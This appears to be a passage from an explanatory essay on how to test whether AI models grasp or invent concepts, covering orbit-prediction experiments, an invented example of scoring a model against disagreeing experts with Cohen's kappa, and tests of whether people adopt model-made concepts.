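Benson-Tilsen's third sign was drawing out what an idea implies, which can be tested cleanly with planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the kind behind most language models on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, scoring above 0.9999 out of 1, even for solar systems it hadn't seen.

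The researchers then tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, which says that the force between the sun and a planet is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. They gave the network some true forces, trained it a little further to predict the rest, and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program found Newton's law every time when it was applied to a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

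The network seems to have learned only what its original task required. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with networks trained on the board game Othello. When they further trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board usually allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one.

This kind of test needs no definition of gravity, but the tester must know the right law in advance, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. Failing the test also doesn't necessarily show a lack of understanding. Kepler could predict orbits very well, and it would be odd to say he didn't understand them, but he would have failed too because Newton hadn't yet worked out the force.

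*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that what a network learns depends heavily on how the experimenter sets it up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so their network had to learn that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001. It learned this only roughly, which made distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

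They also varied how far back a network could look. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

A network given only the last two positions has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force. A network given a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse to it and continue the curve. The networks given a short history did develop internal representations of Newton's force, while those given a long history fitted ellipses, as Kepler had.

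So two networks can both predict orbits while relying on different ideas, and a test of prediction alone wouldn't tell them apart. The result also shows that networks of this type can avoid the earlier failure. But Liu and colleagues chose the short view because they already knew that Newton's laws require no more than that, a hint that someone looking for an unknown law wouldn't have.

### Scoring a model against experts who disagree

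Unlike puzzles and orbits, a contested concept has no answer key. A tester can use experts' verdicts instead, provided she also measures how often the experts agree. Some disagreement is normal even for a narrow task. When four members of the team behind the 2025 ConceptARC study independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of classifiers agreed on an average of 84.8 per cent of the rules.

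Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model understands consent (the numbers here are invented). She collects 160 short cases, 40 each from surgery, medical research, contact sport and website privacy. In one, a patient signs a form after taking a sedative. In another, a rugby player gets hurt in an illegal tackle, and in a third, someone clicks "Accept" on a website because the other button is hard to find. For each case, she asks three experts from the relevant field to judge independently whether the person consented to what happened, and she asks the model the same question.

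In each field, the three experts all agree on 28 of the 40 cases and split two to one on the other 12. Three experts form three pairs, so 40 cases give 120 comparisons. All three pairs agree on a unanimous case and one pair agrees on a split one, so the pairs agree in 3 × 28 + 12 = 96 comparisons, or 80 per cent.

In the first three fields, the model's answer always matches the majority, so it agrees with all three experts in the 28 unanimous cases and with two of them in the 12 split cases. That makes 3 × 28 + 2 × 12 = 108 agreements, or 90 per cent. So a model can agree with the experts more often than they agree with each other just by always matching the majority.

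Somebody clicked "Accept" in all 40 website cases, and the model classifies every such click as consent. All three experts say yes in 14 of these cases, two say yes in 6, one says yes in another 6, and none says yes in the other 14. The model therefore agrees with 3 × 14 + 2 × 6 + 6 = 60 of the 120 expert judgments, or 50 per cent.

| Field (invented numbers) | Experts agree with each other | Model agrees with experts |
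|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 80% | 90% |
| Medical research | 80% | 90% |
| Contact sport | 80% | 90% |
| Website privacy | 80% | 50% |
| All cases | 80% | 80% |

Overall, the model agrees with the experts exactly as often as they agree with each other, yet it has missed one whole group of uses. A common correction for luck, Cohen's kappa, makes this plainer. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that was possible. The experts say yes to half of the website cases, so chance gives 50 per cent. Their kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, and the model's is 0. (In the real study of ConceptARC rules, Beger and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.70.)

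The overall score also depends on the mix of cases. If only 5 per cent of them were about websites, the model would score 88 per cent and appear to beat the experts. The tester should therefore report each field separately and collect enough cases in each. With 40 cases, the website score has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, but with five cases it would be nearly 40 points. She also can't report on a use she didn't think to include. If she collected examples of "hard" only from steelworks, she wouldn't find out how the model applies the word to rubber.

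The same cases could test whether a model can revise a concept. The tester might add a condition, such as that nobody can consent if they would lose their job for refusing, and ask everyone to judge again. She should then score only the cases in which the experts changed their minds, because if those were 16 of the 160, a model that ignored the new condition could still be right about the other 144.

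Agreement with experts is a sensible measure of whether a model can use a concept as specialists do, but it is less suitable for testing whether the model's idea of consent is a good one. An answer that took account of something the experts had overlooked would lose marks, and patients or rugby players might judge cases differently from the people who advise them.

### Concepts that people adopt

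Experts also can't grade a model's understanding of a concept that none of them has yet. In the hardest test, a model would have to produce such a concept, and testers would wait to see whether people adopted it. In the comments under Benson-Tilsen's essay, one reader took his argument to imply that no language model would produce a concept that people adopted within three years. The reader suggested counting a concept as adopted if more than 10 per cent of people in a field used it, or if it appeared in a widely cited paper.

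Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed, but he expected some weak borderline cases in which a model had helped a little. He would be really alarmed by a model that made new concepts as good as a human scientist's, and as often, in a field that needed them. One objection was that an AI could become extremely capable just by using existing concepts well. He replied that he wasn't calling the lack of new concepts an obstacle. He thought a system able to make new concepts would probably have other properties that make it dangerous.

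An adoption test doesn't require anyone to define the concept or say what understanding it involves. People take up a concept because it helps them with their own work. The test also deals with a trick that Benson-Tilsen described. He could write a short program that invents kinds of topological space (roughly, a set of points with some notion of nearness). For each ordered pair of properties on a list, it would define a kind of space in which any subset with the first property also has the second. With 50 properties, it would print 2,450 definitions, and he guessed that some would be new and useful. But somebody would have to find those few, and that person would deserve most of the credit. Benson-Tilsen would have been impressed if a model had been the first to think of one of the standard notions of curvature.

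It can also be hard to say who made a concept if researchers studying a model's internal workings find a useful idea there that the model never put into words. Benson-Tilsen thought researchers might find such ideas, but guessed that the ideas would take far more data to form than human ones, and would be "weirdly flat" and unsuited to much of what people do with concepts.

Failing the adoption test would show very little about a model, because most scientists never produce a concept that a tenth of their field uses. Passing isn't perfect evidence, since people also adopt ideas because they are fashionable or come from a famous laboratory. The test also doesn't measure independent reinvention, which the angular momentum experiment was meant to test.

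AI-written mathematics is a natural place to look for new concepts, though a new proof needn't contain one. A proof can settle an old question using only existing ideas, which may take great skill. A proof assistant can't tell us whether a proof contains a useful new concept, because it accepts both pointless and useful definitions. Paul Cohen's 1963 proof about the axiom of choice did introduce a new idea, a technique called forcing, which other set theorists soon used to answer their own questions.

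The mathematics that AI systems wrote in 2026 would have to pass the same test. The evidence would be a definition or method that first appeared in a model's work and that mathematicians then chose to use on problems the model hadn't been given. Counting new theorems can't provide that evidence, and a few months is too little time to judge. Most mathematicians took well over a decade to see the significance of the axiom of choice.
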